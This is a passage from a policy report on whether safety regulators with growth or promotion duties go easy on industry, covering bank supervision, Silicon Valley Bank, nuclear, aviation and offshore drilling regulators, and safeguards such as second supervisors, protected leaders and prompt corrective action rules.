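The European change had a similar effect in calmer times. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks under the stricter supervisor cut lending to the same firm by about 10 per cent more than other banks did. Firms that had relied on the affected banks ended up with lower sales, investment and employment. Smaller banks, which still had the gentler supervisor, took on more of the risky borrowers.

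Less lending isn't always a loss, because banks sometimes keep lending to failing firms to avoid admitting that earlier loans have gone bad. Correia and colleagues cite research from Portugal in which inspections made banks less willing to do this. They also cite *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019), which used 15 European loan registers and found that supervision reduced credit to risky firms but increased it to firms that were up to date with their payments.

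In ordinary times, closer supervision may not slow growth. The Federal Reserve pays extra attention to the largest banks in each of its twelve districts, so a bank that ranks near the top in one district might rank much lower in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compared top-ranked banks with similar banks that received less attention. The closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. However, the paper compared how much time supervisors spent on banks, not how harshly they judged them.

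Strict supervision may even raise lending by forcing badly run banks to improve. In *The death of a regulator*, João Granja and Christian Leuz study thrifts after Congress abolished the OTS and other agencies took over its work in 2011. They confirm that the new supervisors were stricter. The former OTS banks then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 per cent, which a shift away from mortgages after the crisis could not fully explain. The increase came mainly from banks with plenty of capital. Banks with little capital would have had less room to respond to criticism by lending more.

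Investors may not want light supervision either. When the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its remote monitoring of some banks, their share value fell by about 7 per cent relative to book value (Bisetti, 2017, *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*). Those banks also did more to make their reported earnings look better. Supervisors had apparently been doing some of the checking that shareholders would otherwise have to do.

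Strictness therefore seems to do the most harm when a supervisor suddenly demands more of banks that are short of capital. A supervisor that stays strict in good years may avoid much of that harm, because banks enter the next downturn in better condition. State examiners' leniency in recessions suggests that this policy is hard to maintain.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018 Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face tougher rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply those rules to banks with more than $100 billion, and in 2019 it chose a lighter version for many of them. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015.

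The bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion of assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

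Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable it was and to force changes. The bank had 31 open supervisory criticisms, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr argued that the easing after 2018 had weakened the rules and encouraged "a less assertive supervisory approach". Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent.

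The change in the rules made some difference. Barr's team estimated that under the old liquidity rule the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and 17 per cent short in February 2023. That would have been a clear warning, but it might not have saved the bank, because few banks could survive losing so many deposits in a day. The bank also largely escaped the Federal Reserve's stress tests, though these had mostly assumed that interest rates would fall.

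Randal Quarles, who led supervision when the rules changed, denied telling examiners to go easy. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that a single board member had overseen the review and called for an independent one. Barr had been in charge of supervision for the bank's last eight months, so he had some interest in blaming an earlier policy. Signature Bank's failure two days later also complicates the story, because the FDIC and New York State supervised it, not the Federal Reserve. The FDIC's own review blamed poor management at Signature and a shortage of examiners.

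No law had given the Federal Reserve's supervisors a growth objective. If Barr was right, they acquired something like one informally, as Congress eased the rules in the name of growth, the agency's leaders asked for lighter supervision, and examiners became hesitant. The case also shows that an agency's strictness can change, since federal examiners were the stricter ones in the rotation studies.

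### How American supervision has changed since 2025

Bowman became vice chair for supervision in June 2025. That November the Federal Reserve published principles under which examiners should concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on banks' processes and paperwork. It also planned to cut the staff of its supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. Most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, which this cut did not cover. Under a revised rating system, a large bank can now count as well managed even if one of its three scores is deficient.

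Other agencies took similar steps. In October 2025 the FDIC and the OCC proposed to limit most of their formal criticisms to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The OCC dropped its fixed list of examination procedures for small banks starting in January 2026. The revision of CAMELS takes the same approach.

Growth has been an explicit aim of this programme. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, chairs the council of financial regulators, and in December 2025 he told it to look for rules that unduly burden the economy. He argued that slow growth is a threat to financial stability. A presidential order of February 2025 had already extended White House oversight to the independent agencies, including the Federal Reserve's bank supervision but not its interest-rate decisions.

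The reformers can reasonably point to Silicon Valley Bank. Its examiners had filed dozens of criticisms, many about governance and procedures, but did not act in time on the interest-rate risk that sank it. Fewer and sharper criticisms might have worked better. But the bank reported enough capital until its last week, so an examiner who had to wait for clear financial harm might have had even less to act on.

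Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor who oversaw bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, raises the more basic question of what examiners should add when modern capital and liquidity rules already reflect the agencies' view of how safe a bank should be. The agencies have said that their guidance is not legally binding, but he notes that they have offered only general statements about how supervision should relate to the rules. Without a clearer answer, it's hard to tell whether an examiner who asks for less than before is being lenient or has stopped overreaching.

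### The effect nobody has measured

The studies described here measure local ties, fees, competition between supervisors and the number of examiners. None compares officials with a written growth mandate to officials without one. The state and federal examiners in the rotation applied the same standards to the same banks, and the German supervisors worked under the same capital rules before and after 2014.

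The effect of a written mandate is hard to isolate because the mandate usually covers a whole country from a single date. When Parliament gave the Prudential Regulation Authority its growth objective in 2023, no other British supervisor was examining the same banks without that objective.

The American results make it plausible that a written growth mandate would matter, because state examiners went easier in recessions even without one. But that could also mean a written mandate would change little, if officials already care about local jobs as much as they ever will. A growth clause might have the least effect on agencies that already depend on the industry's fees or goodwill, and the most on those that have been distant from it, though no study has yet tested this.

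## Does splitting promotion from safety work?

Taking promotion away from a safety body removes one reason for leniency, but that alone has rarely made the body strict. Governments have tried it after failures in nuclear power, aviation, offshore drilling and, in Britain and Ireland, banking. The American regulators mostly kept their old staff or their dependence on the industry, and improved only after another accident or years of further reform. Since 2024, the United States has also begun to reverse two of its splits.

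### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, but only as far as national defence and public health and safety allowed. But critics complained through the 1960s that its safety rules were too weak. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work.

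Congress split the AEC in 1974 without waiting for an accident. It wanted to answer the critics and, after the 1973 oil embargo, to have one agency develop new energy sources. That agency took over the AEC's research and promotion and soon became part of the Department of Energy. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety.

Four of the NRC's first five commissioners had AEC experience, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026), and most of its staff came from the AEC too. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The AEC had approved the plant's construction and the NRC had approved its operation. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC four years after the split. The NRC then posted its own inspectors at every plant and ordered many changes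 to equipment and training. No American reactor has had such a serious accident since, but the industry also set up its own inspection body after the accident, so the improvement isn't due to the NRC alone.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote civil aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics asked why the FAA had let this fast-growing low-cost airline keep flying. That October, Congress deleted the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties and made safety its highest priority.

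This was a much smaller change than the AEC's break-up. The FAA still had to encourage the development of aviation, and no other body took over any of its work. Legislators wrote in the report accompanying the bill that they did not intend to change how the FAA was organised or what it did. They wanted to deal with the public's impression that it had a conflict of interest.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had done much of the checking. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development, and the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know this. Of the Boeing employees who answered a 2016 survey about this checking work,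 39 per cent said they had felt undue pressure. A House of Representatives committee later found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request.

The duty to promote aviation can't easily explain this, because Congress had deleted it 20 years earlier. The FAA didn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, and Boeing knew far more about its own planes. Congress also kept pressing the FAA to delegate more, including in a law it passed weeks before the first crash. A separate agency for promoting aviation would not have changed any of that. In 2020 Congress instead tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

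The FAA's record with airlines is much better. US passenger airlines flew from February 2009 until January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. Better aircraft and the airlines' own reporting of errors help explain this, so the 1996 change may have had little to do with it.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for expanding nuclear power. In 2009 a geologist warned one of the agency's expert panels about a huge tsunami that had struck the coast near the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the year 869. The agency had still not made the plant's owner build better defences when a tsunami flooded the plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. A parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed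 collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The new regulator wrote stricter rules and made every reactor pass a new review. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025. In 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

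Of all these cases, Japan's regulator changed its behaviour most clearly after a split. But the Fukushima accident would probably have made any Japanese regulator stricter, and courts and local governments also kept reactors closed. In 2023 parliament gave some power back to the industry ministry. It moved the limit on how long reactors may operate out of the law the regulator enforces, and let the ministry approve operation beyond 60 years by not counting time a reactor had spent shut down. The regulator still checks the safety of ageing reactors. One of its five commissioners voted against the change, objecting that it had not been made for safety reasons.

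### Do regulators with one job perform better?

In *Structured to Fail?*, a doctoral thesis that became a book in 2017, Carrigan (2012) compared 144 American federal agencies. From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme, partly on whether it was meeting its goals. Carrigan combined these grades into a score out of 100 for each agency, weighting each programme by its budget.

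| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another major task | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies with both kinds of task scored about 9 points lower than the rest. The gap stayed about the same when he allowed for each agency's budget and either its political leaning or its department.

Agencies that combine regulation with other tasks perform worse than other agencies, and they do about equally badly on both kinds of work. They scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the others. The regulatory score should have been the lower one if the other tasks were crowding out regulation, which is the usual explanation. Unclear goals explained only part of the gap between these agencies and the rest. About 29 per cent of their staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related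 to the agency's goals, against 32 per cent elsewhere. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies running more programmes did worse, which suggests that having too much to manage may matter as much as having conflicting goals.

These scores are a poor guide to safety. They measure how far agencies met their stated goals, as judged by officials working for President George W. Bush. Those officials tended to give more conservative agencies higher marks. An agency with easy goals could score well while its industry became more dangerous. A mixed agency's second task might be research or handing out grants, which need not conflict with safety. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. Some agencies have two tasks because the tasks are hard to separate, so the comparison cannot predict what would happen if Congress split a mixed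 agency.

### Was the dual role to blame for the Gulf oil spill?

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department created in 1982, sold companies the right to drill for oil and gas offshore, collected the government's share of the income and regulated safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. About a month later the interior secretary announced that he would give each job to a separate body.

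Many people blamed the combination of leasing and safety. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, argued that the 1982 merger created a dangerous conflict of interest. He noted that the MMS had given companies hundreds of exemptions and let them draft rules that suited them. The national commission on the spill found in 2011 that putting leasing and safety in one office had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals".

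Carrigan thinks this explanation is too simple, and he treats the agency's two possible conflicts separately. The first was between collecting revenue and regulating safety. The MMS's revenue staff were mostly in Colorado, while its main offshore office was in Louisiana, and the two groups had different skills and computer systems. Carrigan argues that if the MMS had been sacrificing safety for money, the revenue side should have been doing well, but Congress mostly criticised that side.

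The second conflict was between leasing and safety. Staff working on these two goals did work closely together, so Carrigan accepts that one goal could have undermined the other. But he attributes the agency's emphasis on drilling mainly to politicians and the public. From the mid-1990s, Congress and successive presidents wanted more American oil. Congress held no hearings focused on offshore safety regulation in those years and gave the biggest budget increases to the parts of the agency that handled leasing. A 2006 law told the MMS to offer more than eight million acres for drilling within a year. Polls also showed growing public support for drilling. A regulator with only a safety goal would have faced the same pressure, and Carrigan doubts it would have acted very differently.

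He also points out that the department had already tried separate bodies. Before 1982, one bureau leased offshore sites and another regulated them. The two bureaus duplicated some work, neglected other work and failed to stop companies from removing oil without reporting it.

Carrigan argues persuasively that politicians set the MMS's priorities, but that doesn't show the agency's structure was blameless. He concedes that a split could help if it protected officials from pressure. The head of a separate safety bureau could at least have objected to the leasing targets without criticising their own agency's work. As Carrigan says, the low number of spills before 2010 doesn't settle the matter either, because a rare disaster can follow many years with few spills.

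The new safety bureau was slow to improve. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the bureau had not fully fixed the weaknesses in investigation and enforcement that the spill had exposed. According to later GAO testimony, the bureau was still using investigation policies from before the spill and had reversed some of the reforms meant to protect the environment. By 2021 the GAO judged that the bureau had met all the criteria for this reform, after a programme of more than 180 changes, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. That was a decade after the split, and the managers who carried out the programme deserve most of the credit.

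### A body that still does both

Since 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had a mandate both to spread the benefits of nuclear technology and to make sure, as far as it can, that countries do not use its help to build weapons. One department helps countries use the technology for purposes such as power and medicine, and another inspects nuclear sites. Both answer to the same director general.

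At the IAEA, promotion helps make inspection possible. Governments can refuse inspectors from an international body, and many poorer countries accepted limits on nuclear weapons partly because they expected help with peaceful technology in return. If the IAEA had only inspected, it would probably have had fewer places to inspect. A national regulator doesn't need such a bargain, because it can require a company to let it in.

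Brown and Kaplow found in 2014 that countries receiving IAEA help related to making nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The help may not have been the cause, since countries that already wanted weapons may have been more likely to ask for it. The IAEA's best-known inspection failure had a different explanation. Before 1991, Iraq hid a weapons programme at sites it had not declared, where inspectors had little power to look.

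Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, ask what AI governance can learn from the IAEA's two missions, because hopes and fears about AI resemble earlier ones about nuclear technology. The IAEA's bargain applies best to AI, since an international body might persuade countries without advanced AI to accept checks on dangerous uses in return for access to useful systems. Inspection applies less well, because the IAEA can weigh uranium and plutonium, while someone can copy an AI model without leaving any material to count.

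### What a split can cost

Separating the jobs can leave the regulator with less knowledge. The people who develop a technology often understand its faults best, and after a split they work somewhere else. Congress partly dealt with this in 1974 by giving the NRC a research office of its own. A split also makes coordination harder. In offshore drilling, for example, the safety bureau needs to know a site's geology before it approves a well, but the leasing bureau learns this when it values the site. In its plan for breaking up the MMS, the Interior Department said the new bureaus would still need "close program coordination".

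A more serious objection is that a regulator with no stake in an industry will stop it from growing. Jack Devanney, who writes about the economics of nuclear power, argues that a safety-only regulator with the final say guarantees stagnation. He says that the AEC approved cheap plants that harmed no member of the public, and that Japan built about 60 reactors in less than four years each, on average, while its regulator belonged to the industry ministry. France also built most of its reactors when its safety service was part of the industry ministry. Devanney would prefer a compensation scheme, but if a government must entrust nuclear power to officials, he wants the same officials to be responsible for both power and safety.

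The timing does not fit this argument well. American electricity companies had begun cancelling reactor orders by the mid-1970s, when demand for power slowed and interest rates rose. In 2012 the NRC approved four new reactors in Georgia and South Carolina. The owners abandoned the South Carolina project in 2017 because of its cost, and the Georgia reactors cost more than twice their original budget. France had finished its last reactors of that era several years before its regulator became fully independent in 2006. In Japan, the arrangement that Devanney praises ended in the meltdowns at Fukushima.

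Devanney is right that officials responsible only for safety can ignore the harm caused by delaying or blocking a technology. He recalls asking Indonesian regulators to compare nuclear power with coal, and one replied that coal's problems were not his concern. If delaying a reactor means burning more coal, the delay may kill people. But a government can tell a regulator to count those deaths without making it responsible for the nuclear industry's success. Officials would then compare one danger with another and have no reason to favour a reactor that replaced clean power.

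### How governments undo a split

In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), Carrigan said that governments break agencies up after a disaster and put them back together about 20 years later. The separate offshore bureaus lasted 15 years, until the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, merged leasing and safety again in a new Marine Minerals Administration on 10 July 2026.

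The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that combined the bureaus, gives two main reasons for doing so. It says that separate bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mainly blamed the companies. It doesn't mention the national commission's finding about confused goals. The order keeps the post-2010 safety rules and tells the new director to expand inspections. It also leaves revenue collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest. Carrigan's evidence suggests that the order separates the wrong function, because revenue collection had little effect on safety, while leasing could conflict with it.

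The administration had also proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 per cent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). The commission's lead investigator called the merger plan "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thought a well-designed merged agency could still focus on safety. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer, said the aim was efficiency and that the oil industry had not pushed for the merger, according to *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (Holland & Knight, 2026). In August, according to *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026), the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced a move to Halliburton, which had cemented the Deepwater Horizon well.

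The NRC is still separate from the Department of Energy, but it has regained a growth mandate. Congress began the change in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 by telling the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear energy. A regulator could comply by dropping pointless steps. In January 2025 the NRC rewrote its mission statement to include enabling nuclear technology.

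President Trump went further in May 2025. His executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, says the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It faults the NRC for trying to protect Americans from remote risks instead of "efficiently promoting" nuclear energy, and aims to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. The order comes close to making promotion and safety equal objectives, the arrangement Congress abandoned in 1974.

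The order also changes the NRC's incentives. The NRC charges companies by the hour to review their applications, and according to the order, this rewards delay. The order therefore calls for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and a cap on the fees. Once a review reaches the cap, every extra hour costs the NRC money, so an engineer who wants more tests on an unusual design will have to justify the expense as well as the delay.

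In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first NRC commissioner a president had ever dismissed, and the Supreme Court later upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Geiger reports that more than 500 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 staff left during 2025, including many senior technical experts. Three of the five current commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. One of the three is the chairman, Ho Nieh, but he also spent more than 20 years at the NRC and was once an inspector at a plant.

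New rules followed in the autumn of 2026. Hearings on disputed licences will begin before NRC staff finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Opponents may therefore have to argue their case before they see the staff's conclusions. The independent committee of reactor experts that advises the NRC will focus on new designs and other important safety issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). The committee's chairman supported the change.

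According to the NRC, a third rule lets companies rely on safety approvals the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already given to a demonstration reactor. This avoids repeating good tests. But the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, and under Trump's order the NRC should not re-examine risks the department has already addressed. If the department misses a fault, the NRC may not look for it.

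In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, former NRC chairs Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025) warned that the White House's changes could have dangerous unintended consequences. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, blame part of the pressure on AI companies' demand for electricity. Nieh replies that "enabling" means matching rules to actual risks, not taking shortcuts. A milder assessment, *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, credits the NRC with working to preserve its independence while speeding up licensing.

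The results so far mostly concern speed. The NRC (2026) reports that it renewed one plant's licence in under 12 months, its fastest ever, and issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. Some of the old delay was evidently unnecessary, since Congress, with support from both parties, had asked for faster licensing. The new reactors are not running yet, so nobody can judge their safety.

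The speed may not last either. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, points out that nuclear policy has to stay in place long enough for investors to recover the cost of a plant. The next president can revoke an executive order and will have the same power to replace the commissioners.

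## Which institutional designs protect the safety goal?

A government that gives one body both a safety goal and a growth goal can protect safety in six ways. It can have a second supervisor check the body's work, make the body's leaders hard to dismiss, write rules that force officials to act, protect the body's budget, rank the goals in law, and make officials explain their decisions in public. The evidence is strongest for a second supervisor and fairly good for protected leaders. Rules that force action have a mixed record, and researchers have barely tested the other three.

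### A second pair of eyes

If only one official has judged a firm, outsiders can't tell a generous judgement from an accurate one. A second official who examines the same firm can expose the difference, which gives the first a reason to be careful.

It also costs a firm more to influence two officials than one, as Fraccaroli explains in *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*. In the earlier example, silence about hidden losses is worth $1 million to a bank, and each dollar of benefit to an examiner costs the bank $5. If honest reporting is worth $150,000 to the examiner, the bank can buy silence for $750,000. If a second examiner with the same incentives will see the same losses, the bank would have to spend $1.5 million, so it has no reason to try.

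Suppose both examiners also get credit, worth $50,000 to each, for keeping the bank lending. Each will then stay silent for $100,000 of benefit, and the bank's total cost of silencing them falls to $1 million, which is exactly what silence is worth to it. So a second supervisor protects safety best if it does not share the first one's growth goal.

In a 1999 paper, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave a further reason to separate regulators. In their model, each of two regulators has only part of the information about a firm. Neither has enough discretion to do the firm a large favour, so the firm gains less by courting them.

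The strongest evidence comes from the United States, where state and federal examiners rotate in supervising the same banks. The federal examiners, who are more distant from the banks, gave them worse scores, and an early federal visit made later failures cheaper. Fraccaroli (2020) looked for a similar effect across 116 countries from 1970 to 2016. Banks had fewer bad loans where a central bank and a separate agency shared supervision, but the difference was statistically significant only in countries that scored poorly for corruption. A second supervisor may therefore add little where the first is hard to influence. This evidence is weaker than the rotation study because countries that share supervision may differ from others in many ways.

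The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises each large bank through a joint team of its own staff and staff from national authorities, normally led by an ECB official from another country. This arrangement is meant to combine local knowledge with a final judgement made at a distance. It has only partly worked, because supervision seems to have lost some local knowledge when the ECB took over.

A rival body is most useful if it bears the losses from the first body's leniency and the first body needs its consent. The FDIC stood to pay if Washington Mutual failed, but it could not overrule the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Some American agencies have only the right to comment on another agency's actions. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2018) summarises work by Farber and O'Connell, who think these agencies help prevent "group think" and may make decisions seem more legitimate.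 When two agencies have equal power over the same matter, Farber and O'Connell see benefits but also duplicated work.

This safeguard fails if firms can choose between the two supervisors, because the supervisors then compete to attract them. Before 2008, the OTS and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency both overrode state consumer-protection laws, which made their charters more attractive. By contrast, investment funds could not escape New York's attorney general by changing regulator. In 2003 the attorney general sued over illegal late trading in fund shares, a widespread practice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had left alone. The SEC then acted too.

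The main drawbacks of having two supervisors are that firms answer the same questions twice and that, after a failure, each supervisor can blame the other. Outside examiners could instead re-rate a random sample of files without seeing the original scores. This would take little of the firms' time, but it would miss anything the first examiners left out of the file.

### Leaders whom ministers can't easily dismiss

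A minister who wants gentler supervision can replace the head of the agency or hint that they might. Fixed terms and limits on dismissal weaken that threat. *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) cites evidence that mortgage and consumer credit policies are looser before elections, which suggests that agencies need this protection.

Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, tested whether giving bank regulators more independence makes banks safer, using data from about 40 countries between 1999 and 2019. They measured independence by how each country's law treated the appointment, removal and term of the agency's head, the agency's freedom to write technical rules, and the government's power over its budget. After a reform that increased independence, the share of a bank's loans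 that had gone bad fell by 2.8 percentage points.

The published version measures the level of independence on an index covering 98 countries. According to Sowerbutts, each extra unit on the index goes with a share of bad loans 0.4 percentage points lower, or £4 million less in bad loans for a bank with £1,000 million of loans. This estimate isn't comparable with the earlier one, which describes a whole reform rather than a single step on a scale. The later result held for large and small banks and for state-owned and private ones, according to the World Bank's *Does the political independence of banking regulators and supervisors improve financial stability?* It was stronger where the central bank was the supervisor.

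A country may improve its courts or accounting at the same time as it makes its supervisor independent, which could explain part of the link, though the researchers used statistical methods meant to deal with this. The link was weaker during banking crises, and crises are too rare for the researchers to test whether independence prevents them. In the 2020 version, banks also lent less after a reform, and some of the added safety may have come from this. The index combines dismissal with budgets and rule-making, so it can't show how much each contributes.

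It also measures independence in law, which may differ from independence in practice. Germany's BaFin scored low because the finance ministry oversees it and approves its budget, but in 2016 the International Monetary Fund found no sign that the ministry had influenced its supervision. Turkey's supervisor had strong legal independence, but the Fund found several channels through which the government could influence it.

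Independence from ministers can backfire if supervisors are very powerful. The World Bank suggests that this is because the industry has more reason to capture them. Rachel Barkow, a law professor, argued in 2010 that American lawyers had focused too much on whether a president can dismiss commissioners. Presidents rarely need to dismiss anyone because they mostly appoint people who already agree with them. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush each took about 20 months, on average, to get a majority of their own party on a commission, and after that the commission tended to follow their lead.

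Barkow was more worried about industries that face little organised opposition. Her remedies included independent funding, limits on where officials can work after they leave, enforcement powers for the states, and public advocates inside the agency. She also valued bipartisan commissions, because a dissenting member can alert Congress and the public. As a warning, she cited the Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose members were protected from dismissal but whose budget had not risen significantly in decades. The limits on later jobs are the weakest item on her list, because there is little evidence that officials go easy on future employers, and such limits may put off good recruits.

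In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley replied that Congress might never pass structural reforms like these. He proposed an executive branch office to look for and document capture, and suggested that the government might have to adopt its recommendations unless Congress objected. But an office inside the executive branch would be poorly placed to challenge a president who wanted regulators to be lenient.

### The end of most protection in the United States

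In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By law he could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) against Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The majority overruled a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners and, by extension, the leaders of many other agencies. The judgment strictly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research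 Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will.

On the same day, the justices voted 5–4 to uphold Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal. Roberts relied on the founders' belief that politics should not interfere with monetary policy, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The Federal Reserve also supervises banks, so some bank supervisors remain protected because their agency sets interest rates. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in her dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

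Roberts argued for the majority that officials whom the president can dismiss are "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". This is a serious point, because a supervisor who restricts lending makes a choice that voters care about. A president can also dismiss leaders who are too lenient. But safety bodies often protect people against rare disasters, and a president may have left office by the time one happens.

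The Congressional Research Service lists ways Congress could still limit a president's control over a commission, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present (a quorum) or votes from both parties before it acts. Whether these rules protect safety depends on what happens when the commission can't act. A deadlock keeps a product off the market if the company needs approval before selling it, but lets sales continue if the company can sell until the commission orders it to stop. The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between unions and employers, could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member and left it without a quorum.

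### Rules that force officials to act

In 1991 the GAO reviewed 72 cases in which American regulators had dealt with troubled banks, and judged that they should have been tougher in 37. Often the regulators knew the cause of a problem and had let it continue, or the bank had a record of ignoring orders. Later that year, Congress passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action", which makes regulators respond as a bank's capital falls.

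Regulators classify each bank by several capital ratios, and the worst one counts. The table shows two of them.

| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital as a share of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
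| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator must impose further measures, such as a sale of shares or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity, a similar measure, of 2% or less | Regulator must close the bank within 90 days, unless the FDIC agrees to another course |

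If the bank with $1,000 million of loans and $80 million of capital has no other assets, its capital is 8 per cent of its assets, so it is well capitalised by the second ratio. If it admits to losing $50 million, it has $30 million of capital against $950 million of assets, or 3.2 per cent, and must submit a plan. If it then loses another $12 million, its capital falls to 1.9 per cent and the regulator has 90 days to close it. By then an official can't argue that the region needs the credit, because the law already specifies what must happen. The FDIC also reviews any delay and can veto it.

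At first the law seemed to work well. According to the GAO, the number of banks and thrifts in the undercapitalised categories fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and none failed between June 2004 and January 2007. But the economy was strong for most of that time. In the financial crisis that followed, more than 300 institutions failed, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund, according to the GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

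The auditors found that prompt corrective action had done little to reduce the fund's losses on the banks that failed, according to *GAO*, an American Banker news report on the audit. The law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls, but bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually show up earlier. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had applied the law properly but that its reliance on capital had limited its effect. Unlike the thrift regulators of the 1980s, they mostly acted when they were supposed to, but the law required action too late.

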